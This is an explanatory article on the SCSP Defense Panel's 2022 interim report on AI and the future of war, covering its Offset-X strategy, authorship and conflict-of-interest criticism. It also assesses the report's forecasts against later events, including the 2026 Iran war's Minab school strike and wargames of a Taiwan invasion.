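# "The Future of Conflict and the New Requirements of Defense": the 2022 interim report of the SCSP Defense Panel

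## Who wrote the report and what it set out to do

*The Future of Conflict and the New Requirements of Defense* (2022) is a 32-page interim report by the Defense Panel of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank in Arlington, Virginia. It covers how artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies will change war before 2030. The panel argues that China has a workable plan for defeating the US military, and it proposes a strategy of ten initiatives, called Offset-X, in response. An offset strategy is a long-term plan to cancel an opponent's advantage, usually in numbers or geography, with new technology and new ways of fighting. The panel wanted Offset-X to form the framework for the next National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law in which Congress sets defense policy.

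### From federal commission to private think tank

Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, launched SCSP on 5 October 2021. According to SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021), it would make recommendations on America's long-term competitiveness in a world that AI was reshaping. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary federal advisory body that Schmidt had chaired since 2018, had dissolved four days before the launch. Miller (2021), in *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges to Continue*, reported that the team behind NSCAI's final report would continue its work, now funded by Schmidt himself.

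Much of the commission's staff moved to SCSP. Ylli Bajraktari, its executive director, became SCSP's president and chief executive. Robert Work, its co-chair and a former deputy secretary of defense, joined the board. In a September 2022 session with reporters, hosted by the Project for Media and National Security (2022) at George Washington University, Work called SCSP the "follow-on" to NSCAI. The privacy group EPIC, a critic of both bodies, called it a "privatized version" of the commission. In a statement to the Senate, Bajraktari credited Henry Kissinger with urging SCSP's founders to copy the Special Studies Project, which Kissinger and Nelson Rockefeller led in the late 1950s and which helped shape American strategy in the Cold War.

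SCSP (2021) describes itself as a private foundation and a subsidiary of another private foundation, the Schmidt Innovation Fund. Goldman (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war*, gives the parent's full name as the Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, the Schmidt family's private foundation. Schmidt was still SCSP's chair and major funder in June 2025.

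### Staff, advisers and board

A small Defense Panel within SCSP produced the report. Justin Lynch directed it, with Luke Vannurden as associate director and Emma Morrison as research assistant. The senior policy adviser, Ylber Bajraktari (not to be confused with Ylli Bajraktari, SCSP's chief executive), had spent 13 years at the Pentagon. Three defense advisers helped them: Christine Fox, a former acting deputy secretary of defense; Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral; and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who had been the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Greg Grant is also listed as a special contributor.

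Schmidt and a four-member board oversaw the panel. Besides Work, the board's members were Michèle Flournoy, a former undersecretary of defense for policy; Nadia Schadlow, a former deputy national security adviser; and Mac Thornberry, a former chairman of the House Armed Services Committee. The board heard the panels' draft research plans at its first meeting, in October 2021.

These experts are well known in Washington, but SCSP states on the first page that its staff prepared the text, that it reflects many but not all of the experts' views, and that it is not a consensus document. Readers therefore cannot attribute a given forecast to Flournoy or Fox. Three of the senior figures, Schmidt, Work and Shanahan, publicly endorsed the report in quotes included in SCSP's release announcement. Shanahan's statement about the military value of fast software updates matches a passage of the report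 almost word for word.

### From a chapter to a series

A shorter version of the October report came out on 12 September 2022, as chapter five of *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness*, SCSP's survey of all its work. The chapter has the same title and argument, but the October report lists eight strategic trends instead of six, adding the possible use of nuclear weapons and the scale of a modern war between great powers. It also adds a warning about deep fakes and other deception, and an analysis of the first months of the war in Ukraine. The chapter set a target of 2030 for bringing people and machines together in daily military operations, and the report adds intermediate dates of 2025 and 2027, which make the target much easier to check. The chapter describes China's armed forces as "necessarily" suffering a shortage of personnel, but the report says "not necessarily", which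 looks like a correction.

SCSP presented the longer text as the first of six interim panel reports, one for each of its research areas, and released it together with the report on intelligence. Follow-ups on defense came out in May 2023 and September 2025.

### Three questions

Ylber Bajraktari summarized the report for reporters on 26 October 2022, in a briefing that the Project for Media and National Security (2022) transcribed. The panel had asked whether the character of war is changing between 2022 and 2030, and concluded that it is changing rapidly. It had also asked whether China has a plausible theory of victory against the US military, and Bajraktari answered, "Yes. For sure." The panel's ten recommendations came from a third question, how the United States could respond.

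A theory of victory explains how a given way of fighting would make the opponent lose or give in. A large stock of missiles doesn't count as one without an explanation of why firing them would make the other side stop. In the panel's reading, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has such an explanation, and it centers on the American battle network.

A battle network is the linked sensors, communications, commanders, weapons and supplies that a modern force uses to find and strike targets. Suppose a satellite spots a warship. A data link carries the ship's position to a command post, an officer there picks a weapon, an aircraft fires it, another sensor checks the damage, and a supply unit brings up the next missile. If one of these links fails, even an aircraft in perfect order may have nothing to shoot at. SCSP sorts the parts into four "grids": command and communications,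 sensors, effects (the weapons and other means of acting on an enemy), and logistics. SCSP cites a 2017 interview with Work for this framework.

Two more terms recur throughout. Anti-access/area denial, or A2/AD, is the use of missiles, air defenses and other means to keep an opponent's forces out of a region or restrict their movement in it. The standard example is the PLA's long-range missiles, which can reach American bases in the western Pacific. An attritable system is a machine cheap enough that its user can afford to lose it in combat. Such a drone can be worth sending even if it never returns, because the enemy has to reveal a position or fire a missile to stop it. The panel contrasts these machines with the small number of "exquisite", very expensive ships, aircraft and satellites on which the US military has relied.

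The panel calls Offset-X a competitive strategy, meaning a set of building blocks that would let commanders devise specific plans later. It says Offset-X is not a war plan, an operational concept, a shopping list of equipment or a research program, and Offset-X contains no recommendations on lethal autonomous weapons. The panel also says that much prototyping, experimenting and wargaming are still needed to show which technologies work for which task. It drew on published studies, official documents, press reports, its own meetings and some interviews. It did not test its ideas in a war game or estimate their cost, so the report is best read as an informed but untested argument.

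### The three earlier offsets and the "X"

The first offset dates from the 1950s. The Soviet Union had far larger conventional forces in Europe, and matching them soldier for soldier would have been too expensive. The Eisenhower administration relied instead on nuclear weapons, in which the United States was well ahead. That lead shrank as the Soviet arsenal grew.

By the 1970s the two sides were roughly equal in nuclear weapons, but the Soviets still had the advantage in tanks and troops. The Pentagon responded with the second offset, which combined precision-guided munitions, stealth aircraft, and the sensors and networks to direct them. These weapons were meant to destroy advancing formations from a distance, with far fewer shots. They were never used against the Soviet army, but the world saw what they could do in the 1991 war against Iraq, and the PLA studied that war closely.

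As deputy secretary of defense, Work led the third offset from 2014. China and Russia had by then built precision weapons and networks, and the Pentagon looked to AI, autonomy and the pairing of people with machines to regain its lead. When Work left office in 2017, the effort lost its main sponsor and the Pentagon stopped using the name.

In a footnote, SCSP writes that the United States pursued these three strategies from 1950 to 2017 "with great results". That is generous to the third, since the successes SCSP lists in the main text, which are stealth, precision strike and networks, all belong to the second. Offset-X largely continues the third strategy, with the same rivals, much of the same technology and one of the same people, Robert Work.

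The footnote gives two reasons for not calling the plan the Fourth Offset: the list of actions is partial, and any advantage it brings will be temporary and need revision. Bajraktari expanded on the second reason at the Project for Media and National Security briefing, when the moderator asked whether the United States could still dominate AI and cyber as it had dominated nuclear weapons and precision munitions. He said the Pentagon should have no illusion that its gains would last, and would have to keep measuring them against Chinese military thinking as it evolved. Lynch went further, saying the plan did not depend on lasting dominance in AI at all. American forces would like to have the best AI in the world, he said, but without it they could still operate in dispersed units, team people with machines and update software quickly. This claim is more modest than the introduction's talk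 of "military-technological superiority over all potential adversaries," and the two are slightly at odds.

### First reception

The October briefing was low-key, whereas Schmidt and Work had drawn a record audience for the organizers in September. Two participants asked the panel questions before a fire alarm cut the session short, and the staff sent their last answer in writing. Luckenbaugh covered the briefing for the trade magazine National Defense in *China Has ‘Theory of Victory’ to Defeat U.S. Military, Report Finds*. The article accurately summarizes what Lynch and Bajraktari said, but it includes no comment from anyone outside SCSP, and its headline presents the panel's judgment as a finding.

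Much of the favorable commentary that followed came from people who had worked on the report:

- On 5 December 2022 Work and Schmidt set out Offset-X in The Atlantic. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, reposted the article as CNAS's *How to Stop the Next World War* (2022).
- In February 2023 Montgomery and Vannurden recommended the strategy in National Defense's *Emerging ‘Offset-X’ Strategy Addresses Chinese Threat* (2023). They do write "our report", but the note on the authors identifies Montgomery only as a fellow of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies and leaves out his role as an adviser to the panel.
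- In August 2023 Ylber Bajraktari and Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation wrote in Breaking Defense about technologies for defending Taiwan, a subject on which SCSP and RAND had run war games together.

A columnist at 19FortyFive (2022) called Offset-X "aspirational" and observed that offset strategies are not strategies in the classic sense, but recommended both the Atlantic article and the longer report. Responsible Statecraft's *AI weapons investors get an undisclosed advertorial in the Atlantic* (2022) was harsher. It criticized the Atlantic for not telling readers that Schmidt's venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, invests in AI products for the military, or that Work chaired the board of SparkCognition Government Systems, which sells AI for national security. The Atlantic did not respond to a request for comment.

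### Schmidt's investments

On 24 October 2022, two days before the briefing, CNBC reported that Schmidt had invested in AI start-ups while helping to shape AI legislation as chairman of NSCAI, without publicly disclosing the investments. The news site Protocol published its own report on Schmidt's finances a week later. That December, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022) set out the findings of both in a letter to the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin.

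By this account, Schmidt and his business partners had put more than $2 billion into AI companies while the commission was urging the government to raise its spending on AI research to $32 billion a year. Innovation Endeavors had backed Rebellion Defense and Duality Technologies. The Air Force selected Rebellion for contracts worth up to $950 million on its Advanced Battle Management System, and Duality won Pentagon research contracts while Schmidt chaired NSCAI. Schmidt had also invested personally in Beacon, a logistics company that uses AI. He had disclosed that stake to the government, but the public learned of it only later. Warren wrote of the "appearance" of profiteering and asked whether Schmidt had received any ethics waivers. The letter includes no reply from Schmidt and does not establish that he broke a rule.

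All of this concerns his government roles. As a federal advisory committee, NSCAI was subject to a law that requires agencies to check members' interests for conflicts. That law does not apply to SCSP, which is a private foundation. The contributor page of the Offset-X report lists people's roles but not their investments.

The recommendations nonetheless overlap with Schmidt's investments. The report recommends that the Pentagon adopt commercial technology faster and work more closely with private investors. It also proposes extending to allies the joint command network that includes the Air Force system in the Rebellion contract. None of the reporting shows that Schmidt's holdings changed the text, and most of the people who wrote it had spent their careers in defense, where these ideas were common well before 2022. Not all of his interests favored confrontation with Beijing, either. According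 to the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry While Warning U.S*, his private foundation put $17 million into an investment fund with links to Chinese AI in 2019, while he was publicly warning of China's use of the technology.

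## How the report expects war to change by 2030

SCSP breaks the changing character of war down into twelve "dynamics". Eight are strategic, meaning that they concern whole countries and their governments:

- China and Russia already wage a persistent conflict below the level of armed clashes, through cyberattacks, disinformation, sabotage and the theft of intellectual property.
- War is becoming individualized, as data and AI let militaries target particular people.
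- War between great powers is becoming more likely.
- Such a war could be unlike anything Americans have experienced, with missile strikes and paralyzing cyberattacks on US soil.
- It could also turn into a long contest of industry, innovation and political will.
- Critical infrastructure is open to cyberattack. The FBI counted 649 ransomware reports from critical sectors in 2021.
- No one can rule out the use of nuclear weapons.
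- Adversaries may apply new technologies without ethical constraints.

Four more are operational and concern how armed forces run a campaign:

- New technologies are changing how militaries perceive, communicate and decide.
- AI-enabled deception will make it harder to tell truth from falsehood.
- Software will speed up the adaptation of tactics and equipment.
- Sensors and precision weapons are altering the contest between hiders and finders.

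Some of these dynamics describe the world of 2022, and others are predictions. SCSP gives no probabilities and often writes "could" or "may", so later events can strengthen or weaken the evidence for a dynamic but will seldom refute it.

### The individualization of war

SCSP uses this phrase for two developments. One is the targeting of particular people at scale. Individuals leave records of what they search for, read and buy, and governments and companies collect DNA and biometrics. Intelligence services could always build a file on one general, but software that combines these records might do the same for thousands of officers, contractors and analysts at once. The panel regards that scale, precision and speed as new. An attacker could then smear these people, threaten their families or kill them. The panel expects such attacks to slow American operations and disrupt their coordination,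 but not to halt them.

Individuals and small units are also becoming more powerful, as they can increasingly use drones, cyber tools and long-range weapons. Advances in synthetic biology may let more people make pathogens. When a handful of people can do so much damage, it becomes harder to tell whether a state was behind an attack.

The panel's wartime example of targeting is Ukraine's killing of Russian generals, for which it cites a New York Times report on American intelligence help. The example is weak evidence because armies have long hunted enemy commanders, and killing a few generals in a war zone is very different from targeting thousands of people in their homes and offices.

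At the Project for Media and National Security briefing, a participant asked for case studies. Lynch cited the reported gathering of Americans' DNA, the theft of records from the federal personnel office, and TikTok's tracking of its users. He acknowledged that the panel had not seen a clear operational concept for individualization in PLA publications. The panel had started from the technology and found that PLA writing on "cognitive warfare", which aims at how opponents think and decide, seemed to match. That is a reasonable inference about what China could do, but weaker evidence of a plan, since the same data would also serve ordinary espionage.

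The 2026 war against Iran tested the most extreme form of targeting leaders. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) recounts that American and Israeli forces killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei within the first 24 hours. Almost nine months later, Iran was still fighting, under his son. This fits the panel's modest claim about friction better than any hope that killing a leader will win a war outright, but it is little evidence about mass targeting of lesser figures, which remains a forecast.

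### A long industrial war

SCSP expects that knockout blows and decisive battles will rarely settle a war between great powers, because they can recover from a bad start by calling up more people and converting factories. The outcome then depends on how fast each side can replace munitions, ships, aircraft and skilled people, how quickly it can develop new weapons, and how long its public will bear the losses. The panel warns that most Western economies lack the factories for such a war. If American stockpiles ran out, the country's leaders might have to consider "vertical" escalation, a move to more destructive weapons or targets.

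The panel cites no source for its historical claim. The two world wars support it, but Prussia beat Austria in seven weeks in 1866, and Germany beat France in six weeks in 1940. Nuclear weapons complicate the claim further because, as the panel warns, a nuclear power might use them to break out of a war of attrition, which would end the war early and far more destructively.

SCSP's later *Offset-X Evolved* (Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues, 2025) also describes a faster American defeat, in a fictional war over Taiwan in 2027. American factories are only beginning to build replacements when the last of the drones stationed in the area in advance go into action. According to the fictional post-mortem, China needed days to win, not years of attrition. In such a war, the weapons already in place matter more than the ability to build others later.

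The warning about factories has held up better than the one about duration. According to the Hoover Institution's *Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Ukrainian forces were receiving around 200,000 drones a month by early 2025. No American or European manufacturer could then make high-capability drones in the thousands, while the Chinese company DJI held 76% of the global commercial market. In October 2024, China imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which forced the company to ration batteries. China could therefore restrict American production before any fighting began.

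### Hiders and finders

The hider-finder contest is the competition between forces trying to stay undetected and the sensors and weapons used to find and strike them. SCSP expects the finders to gain an advantage. Sensors are spreading, even into space and under the sea, where hiding used to be easiest. Software picks targets out of the data, and precision weapons can hit them almost at once. An army that gathers tanks for a breakthrough therefore risks losing them on the way. To move freely again, it has to defeat or deceive the sensors, find new ways to achieve surprise, or send machines inexpensive enough to lose ahead of its main force.

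The panel concludes from this that preparations for war become easier to detect, which may allow more time for deterrence, but that they also create a temptation to strike first.

If satellites show one country loading troops onto landing ships, its opponent may have weeks to spread out its aircraft, bring in allies and warn that an invasion would fail. But the opponent can also see the ships crowded into harbor, where they are easy to hit, and it knows that its own airfields are just as visible. Whichever side fires first might destroy the other's radars and missile launchers before they can be used. Both sides can work this out, so each has to worry throughout the warning period that the other is about to attack. The panel sees a particular danger in predictive intelligence, because a government could act on a forecast of a decision that its opponent has not yet made.

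Whether transparency helps prevent war or encourages preemption depends largely on whether forces can survive a first strike. If they can, waiting carries little risk and gives the side that wants to avoid war more time to do so, but a side with vulnerable forces may lose by waiting. SCSP does not state this condition, although dispersed forces are central to its strategy. Three years later, Lyons and colleagues describe the same tension without resolving it, writing that transparency "raises the risk of preemption while favoring defense."

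The war in Ukraine did not start in either of these ways. American officials publicized Russia's build-up for months, but this did not deter Russia, and Ukraine did not strike first.

Visibility has not ended surprise, either. *The Character of Future War to 2030* (Hinote and Ryan, 2024), a paper by two retired generals who advise SCSP, notes that Ukraine surprised Russia near Kharkiv in 2022 and in the Kursk region in 2024, and that Hamas achieved complete surprise against Israel in October 2023 despite extensive Israeli surveillance of Gaza. Sensors can record movements but not a commander's intentions. The same weakness matters in the fictional Taiwan war, where China rehearses in full view for months, until fewer and fewer people in Washington heed the alarms. The panel's claim is thus stronger for the movement of large forces than for the timing and purpose of an attack.

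### Ukraine through four grids

SCSP sorted its observations from the first months of the war in Ukraine into the four grids of a battle network.

| Grid | What the panel observed |
|---|---|
| Command and communications | Ukraine moved critical government data to the cloud and obtained thousands of Starlink satellite terminals. |
| Sensors | Citizens reported Russian positions through a government app and a messaging service. The army used AI to check the reports and feed them into targeting. |
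| Effects | Cheap drones and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target, wore down Russian forces. HIMARS rocket launchers hit supply depots, and portable missiles stopped tanks and helicopters. |
| Logistics | Russia's invasion force of about 190,000 overwhelmed its own supply lines and ran short of fuel, food and munitions. |

The first two rows best support the panel's view that networks now shape war. The last row describes a problem that has been familiar to generals for two centuries.

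The panel praised the "astounding" effectiveness of Ukraine's drones. However, the report's sequel, *Offset-X* (Lynch, Lee and colleagues, 2023), cites a 2022 study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, which found that about 90% of the drones used in combat in Ukraine were lost, mainly to electronic countermeasures. The average quadcopter survived three flights and the average fixed-wing drone six. A cheap drone may still be worth its price if it directs artillery onto a target on its second flight, but with losses this high, the effectiveness of an army's drones depends on its supply of replacements.

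The Hoover Institution chapter, with data to early 2025, finds loitering munitions particularly useful for hitting enemy guns and distant targets, but judges that artillery still matters most for both tasks and that drones make it more effective. Ukraine also relies on drones partly because it lacks the airpower to control the sky for long, so a war across the western Pacific could look different. Many of the drones the United States sent to Ukraine became largely ineffective within weeks as Russian forces adapted, which supports the panel's dynamic on adaptation.

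Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, raised a more basic objection in a 2023 Foreign Affairs essay, arguing that the war in Ukraine shows more continuity than revolution. He argued that losses and advances there fall within the range of the world wars, and that results depend heavily on how well troops use cover, dispersion and reserves. SCSP cites Biddle's earlier book *Military Power*, but only on the value and difficulty of combining different arms in battle.

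Two Ukrainian offensives that Hinote and Ryan describe fit Biddle's argument. In September 2022, Ukraine broke through a thinly held part of the front near Kharkiv and advanced deep into the Russian rear. In June 2023, new Western-trained brigades attacked the strongest part of a prepared Russian line and gained almost nothing. Drones and satellites were present both times, and the difference in the defenses explains much of the difference in results. But Biddle wrote before drone production reached its later scale, so his comparison cannot show how much drones had changed the front by 2025.

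The changes since then also affect the panel's proposed remedy. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025) examines drone attacks on American forces in the Middle East and a tabletop exercise on a war with China. It concludes that cheap drones have ended America's near monopoly on precision strike, and that no single defense can stop them all. It also warns that massed Chinese drones could overwhelm US plans to fight in dispersed units. Small units used to be safer partly because they were harder to find than large ones and partly because they were not worth an expensive missile. Cheap precision weapons remove the second protection. Cheap sensors also help the defender. Ukraine, for example, listens for incoming drones with microphones attached to cell phone towers.

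This evidence supports a narrower claim than the panel's. Large forces near a front are easier to find and hit than before, but artillery, fortifications and sheer quantity still matter a great deal.

### Faster decisions

SCSP explains the value of speed through the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model by the American fighter pilot and military theorist John Boyd. A pilot sees another aircraft, works out what it is doing, chooses a maneuver and carries it out. By then the situation has changed, and the cycle starts again. If one pilot completes the cycle faster, the other is always reacting to out-of-date information.

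The panel applies this to whole militaries. More sensors improve observation, and AI helps with orientation by combining their data. Decision aids then help people choose, and sometimes choose for them under human supervision. The panel adds, without citing a source, that data-driven decisions have "a stronger empirical basis, improving their quality." But a faster loop produces better decisions only if the data are right or someone notices when they are wrong. In its dynamic on deception, the panel warns that enemies will feed false information into American systems, but it pays less attention to outdated information.

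### Maven and the Minab school

Stale information was central to the worst known failure of the 2026 Iran war. On 28 February, the first day, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, according to O'Connor. Maven is Palantir's AI-enabled software for combining intelligence and supporting command. The pace was roughly one target every 86 seconds, but planners can prepare target lists long before a war, so this figure does not show how long anyone spent checking each target. Within a month the total reached 13,000.

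A strike on the first day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead, and Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers. President Trump blamed Iran, but a preliminary US military inquiry found the United States responsible.

Several explanations have since emerged, and more than one may be true:

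- **Old data.** The strike relied on outdated targeting information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The New York Times report reprinted as the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* explains that officers are expected to check such information against newer imagery. The agency had historically given Iran's navy, a priority of the 2026 campaign, less attention than its missiles.
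- **Ignored warnings.** Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to verify the old intelligence again, and that people disregarded repeated warnings for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays this account.
- **Poor targeting practice.** Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that the attack was a failure of fundamental doctrine. Old imagery is common, he said, and should only be the start of a targeter's work.
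- **Too much reliance on AI.** Some press reports that cite US officials include this among the causes. Investigators examined whether AI models or other data tools were to blame. According to the Oman Observer's text, Anthropic's language model Claude worked with Maven but did not directly create targets.

If CNN's sources are right, the software contained the warning, and people chose to act quickly rather than check. In that case, the decision process the panel describes would have failed, even if every algorithm worked as intended.

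The Pentagon had not released the findings of its probe of the Iran school strike by 26 November, although members of Congress had called for them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the first two stages of the damage assessment took less than a week, but that leaders held off for months on ordering a standard third stage, a review of the intelligence.

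Minab cannot show whether AI-supported targeting makes more mistakes than older methods. In 1988, long before such tools existed, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. A fair comparison would need error rates for the thousands of strikes in 2026. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterward. Without those checks, he said, a military can't know whether its tools are making things better or worse.

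The war also raises doubts about what fast targeting achieves. By July, the head of US Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, and Iran was still fighting. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". A government can use the OODA loop to act before an opponent can respond, but it needs some other way to decide which actions would end the war.

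### Whether rivals are ethically unconstrained

SCSP contrasts American laws, weapons reviews and ethical guidelines with the conduct of Russia and China, and suggests that whoever ignores such limits could take the military initiative. It gives no example of a military gaining an advantage this way. For Russia, it refers to "appalling actions" in Ukraine and Syria, but the footnote cites an article about a test of a robot tank. For China, it points to mass surveillance and repression in Xinjiang, which is strong evidence of how the government treats civilians but only indirectly shows how the Chinese military would use AI in war.

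The panel adds that China has disclosed no regulations or policy directives on the ethical and lawful use of new military technology. In December 2021, however, China submitted a position paper on military AI to a United Nations conference on conventional weapons, calling on states to keep weapons under human control and respect humanitarian law. In November 2024, Xi Jinping also agreed with President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The panel's narrow wording may still be correct, because these are diplomatic statements that don't set rules for PLA officers. But the panel should have mentioned the 2021 paper, and China could have internal rules that it hasn't published.

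The report's confidence in American restraint now looks less justified. Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth scaled it back sharply soon after taking office in 2025, The Public's Radio reported. Shortly after the Iran war began, he criticized "stupid rules of engagement". Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called the use of outdated intelligence at Minab a failure to take all feasible precautions. This shows that an administration can weaken the safeguards on which the panel's contrast between the American and Chinese systems depends. The two systems still differ, because American reporters and members of Congress can press for answers in public.

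In his written answer after the briefing, Lynch said the panel did not recommend that the United States depart from its ethical standards or its review of new weapons, even if fewer constraints gave rivals an advantage.

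## China's plan for victory and the argument for an offset

SCSP bases its case for a new strategy on three terms from Chinese military writing, two for stages in the development of war and one for a method of fighting.

Informatized warfare is war fought with information technology. Sensors and networks guide precision weapons, and the fighting extends to space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum. The PLA took the model largely from the United States, and SCSP also applies the term to the American way of war. Intelligentized warfare is expected to follow, with AI and autonomous machines taking over much of the sensing, planning and fighting. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, notes that the PLA has released no official guidance on its concepts for this stage, and that definitions of both terms remain deliberately vague.

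An army can use system destruction warfare in either stage. In *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare*, a RAND study of Chinese military books and articles, Engstrom (2018) traces the method to the PLA's reading of the 1991 Gulf War and the 1999 Kosovo War. Yugoslavia lost in Kosovo even though its army survived relatively intact. The PLA concluded that it did not have to annihilate an enemy's forces. If it could stop the enemy's "operational system" (roughly what SCSP calls a battle network) from working, the enemy would lose "the will and ability to resist".

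### An attack in the Western Pacific

Suppose China is landing troops on Taiwan, and American bombers based in Australia have orders to sink the landing ships. A satellite finds the ships, a ground station passes their position to a headquarters on Guam, officers there assign targets, and tanker aircraft refuel the bombers on the way. The PLA could try to destroy the bombers. A commander who follows the doctrine would look for an easier way to make them useless. Engstrom's Chinese sources name four kinds of target:

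| Target | What the PLA might do in this case |
|---|---|
| The flow of information | Jam the data link that carries the ships' position to Guam. |
| Essential capabilities, such as command, reconnaissance and firepower | Dazzle the satellite's sensor with a laser. |
| The physical structure of the network | Hit the ground station and the headquarters with missiles. |
| Timing | Insert false ship tracks, so that officers lose an hour checking them and the real positions go out of date. |

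The bombers may be undamaged, but their crews no longer know where to aim. According to TRADOC (2025), the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command, Chinese forces prefer to attack nodes that are weak but vital, in this case perhaps the ground station or the tankers. TRADOC also says the idea should be familiar to American soldiers, whose own doctrine includes disintegrating and isolating an enemy's forces. SCSP expects the PLA to attack American sensors first, command next or at the same time, and supplies as well.

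In an informatized war, Chinese officers would choose these targets and attack them with missiles, jammers and hackers. In an intelligentized war, software would identify the most important node and pick another as soon as the Americans rerouted their data, and swarms of drones might carry out the attack. The PLA might also try to mislead the American commander, for instance with forged reports. According to SCSP's summary, a 2022 article in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, describes a shift from destructive power to "manipulating cognition".

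### The argument in four steps

SCSP does not number its premises, but its reasoning runs as follows:

1. The PLA has a plausible plan for defeating the US military, and the means to try it.
2. The United States has five strengths that China will struggle to copy.
3. New technology, used through those strengths, will give American forces superiority.
4. That superiority will deter China from attacking.

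The threat from the PLA is a reason to change something, but the case for Offset-X in particular also depends on the other three premises. A reader can therefore share SCSP's alarm and still reject Offset-X.

### Whether the PLA can carry out its plan

The PLA almost certainly has a plan of this kind. Engstrom found the same thinking about systems in hundreds of articles, dozens of military textbooks and China's official defense papers. The PLA also has some of the tools. SCSP lists missiles that can strike American bases and ships throughout the region, dense air defenses, and the Strategic Support Force, which China created to combine cyber, electronic, psychological and some space operations.

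There is less evidence that the PLA could make the plan work. Engstrom warns that many of the capabilities in the Chinese texts were still aspirational. In 2018, for example, Chinese writers counted satellites for early warning of missile launches as part of the system, but China did not have them. The PLA also intends to assemble a complete operational system only when a war is coming, so nobody has seen one perform against a serious opponent.

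SCSP goes further and warns that China hopes to leapfrog the United States through AI. Engstrom had expected gradual refinement, partly because the PLA said it had not yet finished mechanizing. SCSP takes its description of intelligentized warfare from the PLA Daily article and presents the article's seven trends as settled doctrine. But in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, Bassler and Noon (2021) had already reported that the PLA had no agreed definition of the term and no formal plan, and that the writings on it were not authoritative. The PLA Daily article, written by three authors, is therefore weak evidence of what the PLA has decided, though it does show what Chinese strategists discuss.

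Purchases are a better guide. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that about 1.9% of the public contracts the PLA awarded between April and November 2020 involved AI or autonomy. It estimated that the PLA was probably spending more than $1.6 billion a year on such equipment, roughly as much as the US military. Some of the money went into ways to jam and blind American sensors and networks, as the doctrine would suggest. Even so, CSET concluded that the effect on the military balance was not yet known.

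Chinese specialists also have doubts. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022. In the 59 that discussed obstacles, specialists worried about keeping communications open in an intense war, securing networks, collecting good military data and building AI that commanders can trust. Many thought the PLA was behind the US military. They may not have known about secret programs, and some may have censored themselves. Even so, their fears for China's networks were much like SCSP's fears for America's. According to National Defense University slides on the doctrine, the theory also assumes that China's own system keeps functioning.

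Events since 2022 have made the picture less clear. In April 2024 China broke up the Strategic Support Force and replaced it with separate forces for information support, cyberspace and aerospace. The capabilities still exist, but the organization that SCSP took as a sign of integration lasted less than nine years. In October 2025 China's defense ministry announced the expulsion of nine senior officers from the Communist Party, including He Weidong, a vice chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces. In January 2026 it announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the country's most senior general. Turnover on this scale probably makes joint command harder for a time and gives the remaining officers good reason to avoid risks, but it does not reduce China's missile arsenal.

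The Pentagon remains concerned about China's military goals for 2027. Its 2021 report on China, excerpted by the Council on Foreign Relations, described a goal of networking the PLA's forces for intelligentized warfare by that year and warned that this could give Beijing more credible options against Taiwan. The Pentagon's December 2025 report said that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. Beijing could have that ability without deciding to use it.

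The last step in the Chinese theory, that paralyzing a country's network will defeat the country, is also the least certain. Iraq and Yugoslavia were far weaker than the coalitions that beat them. Iran fought on after losing its supreme leader on the first day of the 2026 war. SCSP itself argues that knockout blows rarely succeed between great powers, which is hard to reconcile with its fear of a Chinese one. The plan is more plausible if its aim is limited. To take Taiwan, China would only have to keep American forces away until Chinese troops controlled the island, without making the United States surrender.

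### Wargames and a fictional defeat

The best-known public wargame of such an invasion appeared three months after SCSP's report, in *The First Battle of the Next War* (January 2023) by Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham. They ran the game at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. They set the invasion in 2026 and played it 24 times under different assumptions.

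In most of the games, Taiwan, the United States and Japan stopped the invasion, but China won when Taiwan had to fight alone. The defenders suffered heavy losses even when they won. The United States typically lost two aircraft carriers, 10 to 20 other large warships and hundreds of aircraft, and about 3,200 Americans were killed in three weeks. The study estimated Chinese losses at about 10,000 dead, 155 combat aircraft and 138 major ships.

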